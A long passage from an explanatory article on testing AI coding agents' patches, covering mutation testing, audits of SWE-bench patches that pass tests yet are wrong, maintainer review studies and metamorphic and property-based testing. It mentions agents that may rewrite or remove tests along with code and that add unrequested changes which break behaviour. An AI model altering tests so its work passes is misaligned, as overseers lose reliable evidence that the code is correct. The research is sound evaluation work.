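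| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

All five models in the study did better when they could see the tests, although the weakest, GPT 4.1 Mini, succeeded on only 31.7% of the HumanEval problems. The advantage shrank when the models could try again after a failure. With up to three attempts and feedback from running the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 83.5% on HumanEval without seeing the tests in advance and 98.2% with them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing what results the tests give, which a model can also learn by running them.

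These mutants can also save time. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took about 30 seconds per HumanEval problem, while mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant. But so many of the model's mutants succeeded that each useful one took 37 seconds, compared with 54 for mutmut.

One of the researchers also examined the 65 Gemini mutants that had passed even the larger test sets. Only 9 were equivalent, while 49 were real faults that the additional tests had missed and 7 depended on points the problem statement didn't specify. For HumanEval problem 18, which asks how often one string occurs in another, no test used an empty string.

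Mutants of this kind can reveal gaps in a test suite, but they can't be used to grade it. The prompt specifies faults that the tests will miss, so even a good suite would kill few of them. Grading a suite requires mutants chosen without looking at its tests. The experiment also used short, self-contained functions with complete problem statements. Finding a fault that the tests miss is harder in a large repository whose behaviour is only partly documented.

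### Does a higher score mean more real bugs caught?

Researchers who evaluate tests often use the mutation score to estimate how well a suite catches real bugs. The main dispute about the method is whether the score is a good enough proxy for this. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs simply because it contains more tests. When Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of the same size, most of them written by people, the correlation between mutation score and the detection of real bugs largely disappeared. Inozemtseva and colleagues had found much the same for coverage, although they measured effectiveness by mutants killed rather than real bugs caught.

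*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated both studies with tests written by 11 language models. The models wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that includes the code before and after each fix. They worked from the corrected code, and a suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one. Some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, making 13 configurations. These produced 101,123 tests in total, including a second set written from the buggy code.

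Across the configurations, the average mutation score correlated at 0.863 with the share of bugs detected, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation stayed high when the researchers cut every suite to the same number of tests, at about 0.70 for three or five tests and 0.83 for ten. For suites written by a single model, the correlation was weak.

The results may differ from the older ones because the researchers built their suites differently. The earlier teams drew tests at random from a pool for a whole project, so a larger suite exercised more of the program. Zhao and colleagues made each suite from the tests a model had written for one method. Such a suite may be larger because the method has more behaviour to test, and size was only weakly related to bug detection in their data.

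The correlation of 0.863 supports using mutation scores to compare models, but it comes from only 13 data points, and a strong model may write tests that are better in every respect. The average share of branches covered had almost the same correlation, 0.861, and coverage needs far less computing. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the mutation score using only mutants on lines that the tests had run, its correlation fell to 0.493 and was no longer statistically significant.

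A team that has already chosen an agent needs to know instead whether killing more mutants would make that agent's tests better at catching bugs. The weak correlation within each model does not settle this, because the researchers did not track one method's test suite as someone improved it. They repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the average scores of the draws, so much of the variation between draws came from which methods they contained.

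*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from an experiment that changes the tests. In its system, AdverTest, one language model writes tests and another writes mutants meant to evade them. The first model sees the mutants that the tests miss and writes new tests to catch them. The second then aims new mutants at lines that the tests do not run or where earlier mutants survived. The first model always has the last turn. On 200 Defects4J bugs, the finished suites detected 66.63%, compared with 61.38% for HITS, the best competing method based on a language model, and 44.36% for EvoSuite, an older search-based tool whose tests covered slightly more of the code than AdverTest's.

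The team tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time, using a weaker model on 50 of the bugs.

| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 27 |
| Rule-based mutants instead of model-written ones | 23 |
| Told that mutants survived, but not which ones | 20 |
| Shown the uncovered lines instead of the mutants | 17 |
| No repeated rounds | 13 |

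With 50 bugs, a gap of four could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that model-written mutants are better than rule-based ones. The gap of ten between surviving mutants and uncovered lines is stronger evidence that killing mutants can improve tests in ways that raising coverage does not, even if the mutation score is a poor predictor for any one suite.

### When the code that the tests describe is wrong

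In both experiments, the models wrote their tests from corrected code, but an agent that tests its own patch may be looking at faulty code. Zhao and colleagues therefore also gave the models the buggy versions. One was a Java method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version returned false for "abc" when the second copy was stored in a different type of object. When given the corrected code, a model wrote a test that expected the two to be equal, but when given the buggy code, it wrote one that expected them to be unequal.

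A suite of tests that require the faulty behaviour could have a perfect mutation score, because it would fail whenever the code departed from that behaviour. The agent that wrote Version A could add such a test by requiring [7, 9, 7] to come back unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy code, since the method starts from tests that pass, and any test that exposes the bug fails. For the tests of the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, even across models.

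Models can also make the opposite mistake and write tests for behaviour the code no longer has. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, had eight models write tests for Java and Python programs, and kept only the programs whose tests all passed. They then automatically generated 22,374 variants of these programs and asked the models for new tests in fresh sessions. After small changes to what the programs did, such as a loop that stopped one step earlier, only 66% of the new tests passed. More than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session.

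In one case, the original program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the changed version ignored the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the changed program printed 9. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing familiar programs from their training data instead of working out what the given code did.

Whether that is a failure depends on why the code changed. The test is wrong if the developer meant to ignore the last string, but if the change was a mistake, the test has caught it. In mutation testing, this would count as killing a mutant. The models were not given requirements that could have settled the question, and they were told to write tests that pass on the code provided.

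The researchers also made changes that left behaviour alone, such as renaming variables or adding an empty `else` branch, and the pass rate still fell to 79%. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the changes, because the study began with programs on which a model had already succeeded completely, and a second attempt on the unchanged code would probably have gone less well too. The gap between 79% and 66% is therefore better evidence of how much a change in behaviour matters than the fall from 100%. If a team lets an agent rewrite the tests along with the code, either result is a reason to keep the old tests and review any that the agent proposes to remove.

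### Hardening tests at Meta

Meta uses mutants mainly to produce tests rather than grade them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls these hardening tests. They pass on the current code and protect against regressions, which are later changes that break something that used to work. In the shop's case, the test that expects [7, 9] for [7, 9, 7] would harden Version C, because it passes today and would fail if someone later rewrote the function as Version A.

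Foster and colleagues describe the system, called ACH, and its use between October and December 2024. It begins with a description of something engineers worry about. In this trial the worry was privacy, and the system worked from privacy faults that Meta had found in earlier development. The same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then carries out three tasks:

1. It writes a mutant of a piece of code that contains a similar fault. The system keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests.
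2. It judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and the system discards it if so.
3. It writes a new test. The system keeps the test only if it passes reliably on the original code and fails on the mutant.

Each remaining test catches at least one fault that no existing test catches. Engineers also never have to examine equivalent mutants, because a test that fails on a mutant proves that the mutant is not equivalent. Equivalent mutants that get past the second step only waste computing time.

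The team applied ACH to 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The model wrote 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as non-equivalent, and the system produced 571 tests. Of those tests, 277 ran no lines that weren't already covered, so a tool that looked only for new line coverage would have discarded them. An earlier Meta tool that aimed for coverage produced tests for six times as large a share of the classes, but killed 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH.

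Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They thought only 36% of the tests they rated had anything to do with privacy, but often accepted the others because those tests covered an awkward case or untested code. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp's 56%, so acceptance probably reflects a team's habits as well as the quality of the tests. Foster and colleagues do not report how many real regressions the tests later caught. A killed mutant proves that a test can detect one specific fault, but nobody knows whether a developer or an agent will ever introduce that fault.

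Harman and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which they call the "Regression Only Trap". A hardening test has to pass on the current code, so it cannot reveal a fault that the code already contains. If the shop had already merged Version A, a model might still propose the test that expects [7, 9] for [7, 9, 7], but ACH would discard it because Version A fails it. Harman and colleagues also propose catching tests, which should fail on a faulty change before anyone merges it, at the risk of false alarms.

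## Patches that pass the benchmark's tests and are still wrong

Benchmark tasks come with the developers' reference patch, so researchers can compare the agent's patch against it to look for faults that hardening tests would miss. If a test passes with the reference patch but fails with the agent's, the agent's patch may be wrong.

Several teams have looked for such tests, mostly for SWE-bench Verified patches the benchmark had already accepted. Some rejected about 1% of these patches and others about 20%, so the rate depends a good deal on the method. Two other groups applied a broader standard and checked whether accepted patches also meet reviewers' and maintainers' requirements.

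### Running the rest of the project's tests

The easiest check is to run the existing tests that SWE-bench skips. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files on 877 accepted patches from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing whitespace, and discarded tests that gave inconsistent results on the reference patch.

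On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed a test that the reference patch passes. One Django task required session data to use an older encoding under a particular setting. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing function for decoding the old format could not read the patch's output.

This is the strongest evidence of faulty behaviour in any of the studies, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and still rely on them. Most of these test files were already in the repository when the agent started work, so the agent could have run them before submitting its patch.

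### Comparing each patch with the reference patch

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find faults that the developers' tests miss. It checks patches using differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference in the results.

PatchDiff first runs the existing tests on both versions and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and whose calls reach the changed code. For each function, it shows both patches to a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asks for tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. It keeps a test only if the test passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least one of 20 on the other.

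PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers then examined 77 of the 260 by hand, comparing each with the issue text, the tests and the reference patch. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the undecided cases came from Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure to a file raised an error because the program could not save the figure's canvas, the object that displays it. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out and set it to an empty value when the program reloaded the figure. The developers' version kept the canvas available after loading. The issue did not say which behavior the user wanted, so neither the agent nor the researchers could know.

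If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff detected no difference, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of all accepted patches. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is wide mainly because many issues leave details unspecified.

Some later work overlooks this distinction. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, but it is the share that behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which audits 33 studies and benchmarks, treats finding that a patch differs from the reference patch as separate from judging it wrong.

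Half of the 22 wrong patches passed all of the developers' tests, so PatchDiff found errors that those tests missed. Eleven of the 22 did what the issue asked but broke something else. CodeStory's SymPy patch, for example, disabled the check for imaginary coordinates. In eight cases, the error came from a change that the developers had not made. An agent can therefore introduce errors by making changes that the issue doesn't require, even changes meant to make the code more robust.

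### UTBoost's new tests

Differential testing produces evidence about one patch at a time. Other teams have tried to improve the benchmark's tests so that those tests catch the same mistake in any agent's patch. In *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads the issue, the existing tests and the code, decides where to add new tests, and writes them. When the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the test and both patches.

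One task from seaborn, another plotting library, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The developers' test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works only if both columns lose the same number. When a new test removed a single x value, the patched function stopped with an error.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-benchVerified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and new tests showed that 92 were wrong. Fixing errors in how the benchmark's software reads test results exposed another 79 wrong patches. The software identifies which tests passed from a printed log, and it had misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a test's description, as the name of a test. Correcting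 such errors changed the lists of required tests for 271 tasks.

Together the two corrections exposed 169 wrong patches from 45 agents, including a few that both caught. The leading agent's resolve rate fell only from 55% to 53.6%.

### SWE-ABS

Yu's later project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), had a much larger effect. It uses GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for each task in two stages.

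The coverage stage looks for code the tests never run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then reviews them and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, the system uses program slicing to find the lines that affect, or are affected by, the lines the reference patch changed. It does this by following variables and branches within the same function or class. If the tests don't run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes tests that do.

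In the mutation stage, GPT-5 writes up to two deliberately wrong versions, or mutants, of the reference patch for each task. Each mutant must pass the developers' tests but get something related to the issue wrong. Three language models decide by majority vote whether each mutant is relevant and whether it is in fact equivalent to the reference patch. Their judgements matched a person's on 98% of a sample of 100. GPT-5 then adds a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and relaxes any new test that an equivalent mutant fails.

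One issue asked Astropy, an astronomy library, to ignore capitalization when reading a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only the first two spellings.

Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. Trae with a model called Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, and its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%.

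The tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were no better at catching wrong patches. When 150 of its tasks were checked with the new tests, at least one patch was rejected on 97 of them, and resolve rates fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points. The 150 included only tasks that at least one agent had appeared to solve, so these figures do not describe the whole benchmark.

Many of the rejected patches contain clear mistakes. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies an existing record. One issue asked for the button to depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. One agent required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them never saw the button. In another task, an agent's patch caused Sphinx, a documentation tool, to print the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

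Yu and colleagues' main example is less clear-cut. A Django issue asked for a change to how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The new method uses an environment variable (a named setting that one program hands to another), whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches did not, and they passed because the original test used only a text password, while the new test uses a number.

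The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so calling the 25 patches wrong also requires assuming that Django should accept such passwords. A careful reviewer might still have foreseen the failure, because somebody could easily write a numeric password in a settings file without quotation marks.

### Whether the stronger tests are too strict

Stronger tests may also reject correct patches. OpenAI's audits found that some of SWE-bench Verified's own tests do this. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) requires tests to accept correct patches as well as reject wrong ones.

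Yu and colleagues read the strengthened tests for all 500 tasks and found over-strict ones in 53. One of these tasks came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying a certain type of data. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters. A generated test required output of at most 42 characters, although the issue set no limit.

The researchers corrected the tests for the 53 tasks, and the main results use the corrected tests. When they leave those tasks out, the remaining tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the 11,041, and the average drop is 11.22 points. More than three quarters of the rejections therefore come from tasks where the researchers found nothing wrong with the tests.

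This check is useful, but it does not show how many of the 2,184 rejected patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure counts tasks with over-strict tests, whereas a false rejection rate would count correct patches that the tests rejected. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, putting 47 under faulty logic and 35 under incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that turned out to be correct. In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Yu and colleagues give slightly different shares and report an agreement score of 0.67 between the people who did the sorting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

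The expected results in the new tests are also a concern, because the instructions tell GPT-5 to adjust the inputs or expected outputs until the tests pass on the reference patch. Whatever the reference patch does on an unusual input can therefore become a requirement, even if the developers never thought about that input. The only safeguards are the loosening steps and the researchers' own reading, which no outside group has repeated. The tests show that 2,184 patches differ from the reference patch on some input. Many of those patches are plainly wrong, but the share with a demonstrable fault is probably lower than "one in five".

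### Why the estimates differ

STING, a system by Li and colleagues, provides a third result for some of the same agents. Like SWE-ABS, it creates wrong versions of the reference patch and writes tests to reject them, but it uses a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate drops when each set of tests is added to the benchmark.

| Agent | Original resolve rate | UTBoost | STING | SWE-ABS |
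|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 1.2 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 0.6 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 0.6 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

Since the agents are the same, the differences must come from the tests. UTBoost does not aim its tests at wrong patches, as SWE-ABS does, but this explains less than half of the gap between them. The tests that GPT-5 wrote at the start of the SWE-ABS process, before any slicing or mutants, already rejected patches in 190 tasks. Slicing raised the number to 198 and mutants to 251. The rest of the gap may exist because GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, which UTBoost used, and because it could see the reference patch and revise its tests after running them. UTBoost's model worked from the issue,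 the code and the existing tests.

The gap between STING and SWE-ABS may partly reflect STING's stricter filtering. STING rewrites the reference patch in ways that should not affect its behaviour, such as by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten copy. A language model then screens out tests that seem to depend on how the developers happened to write the fix. Together these steps removed 23% of the proposed tests, leaving 1,014 that cover 211 tasks.

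Rewriting can't catch every over-strict test. A test that enforces the 42-character limit in pytest would remain, because a rewritten copy would still shorten the text to 42 characters. Only the model's screening could remove it. Li and colleagues also examined 66 of the newly rejected patches and judged them all invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. STING may still have missed real faults that SWE-ABS found, and neither team tested how much of the gap this explains.

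Across ten agents, STING rejected 329 patches, about 9% of those that had passed. Wang and colleagues got 11% using a different method and older agents. Until someone checks a random sample of SWE-ABS's rejections against the issue texts, about one in ten is a more defensible estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong than SWE-ABS's one in five.

### Requirements from code review

All of these methods use the reference patch to decide what is right. A reviewer may also ask for things that the issue does not mention, such as keeping an existing interface unchanged. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such requests.

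The researchers collected review comments from merged pull requests in established Python projects. A language model extracted the reviewers' requests, and the researchers filtered out those about formatting, naming, documentation or anything else a program could not test. An agent then looked for a suitable place in a different repository, put a bug there, and wrote a functional test for the fix and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement. Each task also needed two example patches, one that fixes the bug but violates the requirement and one that fixes the bug and meets the requirement. Together they show that the requirement is separate from the fix and can be met.

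The finished benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 repositories. In one task, a program that exports data tables silently accepts a type of data that the file format can't store. The functional test checks that the program now raises an error. The reviewer also requires the error message to name the unsupported type.

The researchers ran four models in the same simple agent, and told it the requirement in plain language along with the issue.

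| Model | Patches that passed the functional tests | Of those, violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| All four models | 644 | 221 (34.3%) |

A vague issue can't explain these failures, because the agent knew the requirement. When He and colleagues withheld the requirement, the share of GPT-5.5's functional patches that violated it rose from 29.5% to 45.4%. The additional failures are harder to count against the agent, since it could only have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code.

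Some models passed the functional tests on fewer tasks when the requirement was stated. GPT-5.4-mini passed on 61.7% of tasks with the requirement stated and 71.6% without it. The researchers ran each model only once per task in each condition, so part of the difference may be chance.

Some of the 221 violations involve behaviour that users would notice, such as releasing a file after use or keeping old programs working. Models often failed to apply a fix everywhere it was needed. GPT-5.5 met 63% of the requirements of this type, and GPT-5.4-mini met 46%. Other requirements, like the one about the error message, are closer to a project's preferences. He et al.'s categories overlap, so the violations can't be divided neatly into defects and breaches of convention.

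SWE-Gate's tests may also be too strict. The researchers confirmed that each requirement test accepts one compliant patch, but a patch that meets the requirement in another way might still fail. They reviewed every task by hand to reduce this risk. The bugs are artificial, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often agents ignore reviewers in ordinary work.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a more direct comparison. It asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

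Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human reference patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would merge patches at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, averaged over five models. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with people's patches and agents' patches, but they may have recognised some of the people's patches, which were already part of the project, and accepted them more readily.

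For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the first two describe faulty behaviour, so the gap is not a defect rate. Poor quality includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's standards, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

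Small matters of style do not explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' unadjusted rate was still 23.8 points below the automated grader's.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise its patch, whereas a human developer usually responds to comments before a maintainer merges the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

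### Older and newer models

Most of the agents in these studies are older than the current ones. UTBoost used a leaderboard from December 2024, and SWE-ABS used one from December 2025. The most recent model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. SWE-Gate includes newer models, but none from the leading generation at the end of 2026.

Yu and colleagues also tested many models in the same simple agent, so the SWE-ABS results give some idea of the direction of change. The new tests rejected 28% of GPT-4o's previously passing patches, 25% of GPT-5's and 21% of GPT-5.2's. The share also fell from 29% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models solve more tasks, so each percentage covers a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the decline. The decline is much slower than the rise in resolve rates, which went from 23% to 72% across the three OpenAI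 models.

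## Metamorphic testing: checking how outputs must change with inputs

Most of the checks that exposed wrong patches on SWE-bench used the developers' reference patch to decide which outputs were correct. An agent working on a new issue has no reference patch, and for many inputs nobody knows the correct output. A developer can write down the expected result for [7, 7, 9], but nobody would do so for a list of a million orders. Some outputs, such as the encrypted form of a short message, are hard to predict even when the input is small.

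The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing what output a program should produce for a given input. Metamorphic testing partly avoids this problem by running a program on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related in the expected way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report.

### What a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must respond when the input changes in a known way. The standard example is the sine function, for which

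sin(x) = sin(π − x)

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still run the program on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.1416, and check that the results agree apart from rounding. If the program approximates the sine as x − x³/6, which is accurate only near zero, it returns 0.833 for 1 and 0.505 for 2.1416, so at least one result must be wrong. The correct value is 0.841, so both are wrong.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen helped to write, give a general definition. Let f be the function that the program should compute. A relation R then covers two or more inputs together with their outputs:

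R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

R must hold for every correct program, so a violation reveals a fault. The tester chooses one or more source inputs and derives the follow-up inputs from them, sometimes also using the source outputs. In the sine example, the source input is 1 and the follow-up input is π − 1.

### Families of relations for code changes

Several kinds of relations are useful for checking code changes. The examples in this table come from the shop's program and its function for removing repeated orders.

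| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffling the orders does not change which ids remain. |
| Duplication | Joining the list to itself does not change the result. |
| Adding irrelevant data | Adding an order with a new id does not affect the other orders in the result. |
| Rescaling | Multiplying every id by 10 multiplies every id in the result by 10. |
| Round trip | Saving the result to a file and loading it again gives the same orders. |
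| Old version against new | A rewritten function returns what the function it replaces returned. |

A relation can also concern running time, for example by limiting how much longer the function may take when the list doubles in length.

Round trips are useful when an intermediate result is hard to judge. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a Java function that should have encrypted a message with the user's key but used a default key instead. Encrypted text looks like nonsense whichever key produced it, so the output alone would not have revealed the fault. Decrypting the text with the user's key revealed the fault because it did not return the original message. If the decryption function had also used the default key, the round trip would have succeeded despite both faults.

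Comparing an old version with a new one is, strictly speaking, differential testing. It is particularly useful for refactoring, which is rewriting code without meaning to change what it does. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six language models make small Python programs faster or simpler. They instructed the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. They then ran each original and its rewritten version on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs.

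Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewritten programs gave a different output for at least one input. Of the 933 programs whose behaviour had changed, 202 still passed the existing tests. Those 202 are about 6% of all the rewritten programs in the analysis. GPT-4o did best of the six models. Current models may do much better, but the existing tests would still miss some of their mistakes.

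A bug fix is meant to change some outputs, so the comparison applies only to inputs whose outputs should stay the same. For the `kernS` crash in SymPy, a tester could collect strings that the old code handled correctly and check that the patched code still turns them into the same expressions. Strings that crashed the old code need a different oracle.

### Joining the order list to itself

The duplication relation distinguishes Version A of the order function from Versions B and C. All three return the source input [7, 9] unchanged. Given the follow-up input [7, 9, 7, 9], Versions B and C return [7, 9], as the relation requires, but Version A returns [7, 9, 7, 9]. The tester did not have to write down an expected result for either list.

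The choice of source input matters even in this simple case. If the source input is [7], the follow-up input is [7, 7], which Version A handles correctly.

This relation may be unfair to Version A, which assumes that equal ids are next to each other. The source input [7, 9] is sorted, but the joined list is not. If the function's documentation requires a sorted list, the follow-up input is invalid and the failure is a false alarm. A tester can avoid this by sorting the joined list before calling the function. The follow-up input is then [7, 7, 9, 9], and Version A returns [7, 9] and passes, as it does for every sorted list under this variant.

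The fair relation to test therefore depends on whether anyone has documented the sort. Running both is still useful, because a patch that passes only the sorted variant depends on the order of its input, and a reviewer may want to know about that dependence even if the documentation allows it.

A plausible relation can also be false for every version, such as "Shuffling the orders does not change the result." Versions B and C return [7, 9] for one order of the list and [9, 7] for the other. The same ids remain after the shuffle, but in a different order, so a test that required identical lists would reject two correct patches.

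### A wrong program that satisfies every relation

Suppose an agent edits Version C to skip orders that have no id, and changes its condition to this:

```python
if order.id and order.id not in seen:
```

The new condition treats an id of 0 as missing, so the function now also drops any order with that id. The shop's test still passes, and so does every relation in the table. Joining the list to itself or shuffling it does not bring the missing order back. Adding an order with a new id does not change the others. Multiplying ids by 10 leaves 0 as it is and turns no other id into 0. Saving and loading the result does not change it. If the agent is rewriting a function that already contained this condition, the old and new versions also return the same result.

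Metamorphic testing detects outputs that are inconsistent with each other, so it misses this function's error, which is consistent. A check that every id in the input also appears in the result would catch it. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about sorting. A check that the output is in order would accept a sorting function that loses elements, so a tester must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

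### Generating the inputs

A single source input exercises very little of a program. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. The property can be a metamorphic relation or a condition on a single run, such as the check that no id goes missing. The method began in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library, and Python programmers commonly use the Hypothesis library.

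A Hypothesis test of the duplication relation could look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_joined_list(ids):
    orders = [Order(id=i) for i in ids]
    assert remove_repeats(orders + orders) == remove_repeats(orders)
```

The `@given` line is the generator, which produces lists of whole numbers, and the `assert` line is the oracle. Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default. Version A fails on any list that contains two different ids, so Hypothesis should find the fault almost at once. It then shrinks the failing input by looking for a smaller one that still fails, so a developer might see [0, 1] instead of a long list of large numbers.

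As Naziri and colleagues explain, the property has to hold only for inputs that meet the program's precondition:

for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then P(x, f(x)) must hold

Here P is the property, and pre(x) means that the program is meant to accept x. If the documentation requires sorted lists, the generator should produce only sorted lists, and when testing a relation, the follow-up inputs must be sorted too. The test can find only bugs that the generated inputs trigger. If the generator drew ids evenly from several billion numbers, a check for missing ids would probably not expose the function that drops id 0.

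The extra effort can make each test far more sensitive. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

Language models can write these tests when asked. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 365 bugs into 40 real Python libraries. Each bug contradicted the library's documentation, escaped the library's own tests and was unlikely to show up on ordinary random inputs. An agent received the faulty library and its documentation, and got credit for a bug only if a test it wrote failed with the bug present and passed with the bug removed.

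When the prompt explained property-based testing, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but with a more open-ended prompt it tended to stop after exposing one bug. In Shukla and colleagues' later tests on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found 85% or 88%, depending on the instructions. Jing and colleagues included only bugs that a property-based test could detect, so these figures don't cover bugs that depend on a network connection or on how a page looks.

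### Relations written by language models

Metamorphic tests are rare in practice. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such tests made up only 1% of the tests in the projects examined. One obstacle is finding a relation that is both true and useful. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), people guess relations, mine them or crowd-source them, so the relations may be wrong. Mathematical optimisation is an exception because its theory supplies relations that provably hold. For example, adding a constraint to a cost-minimisation problem can never lower the minimum cost.

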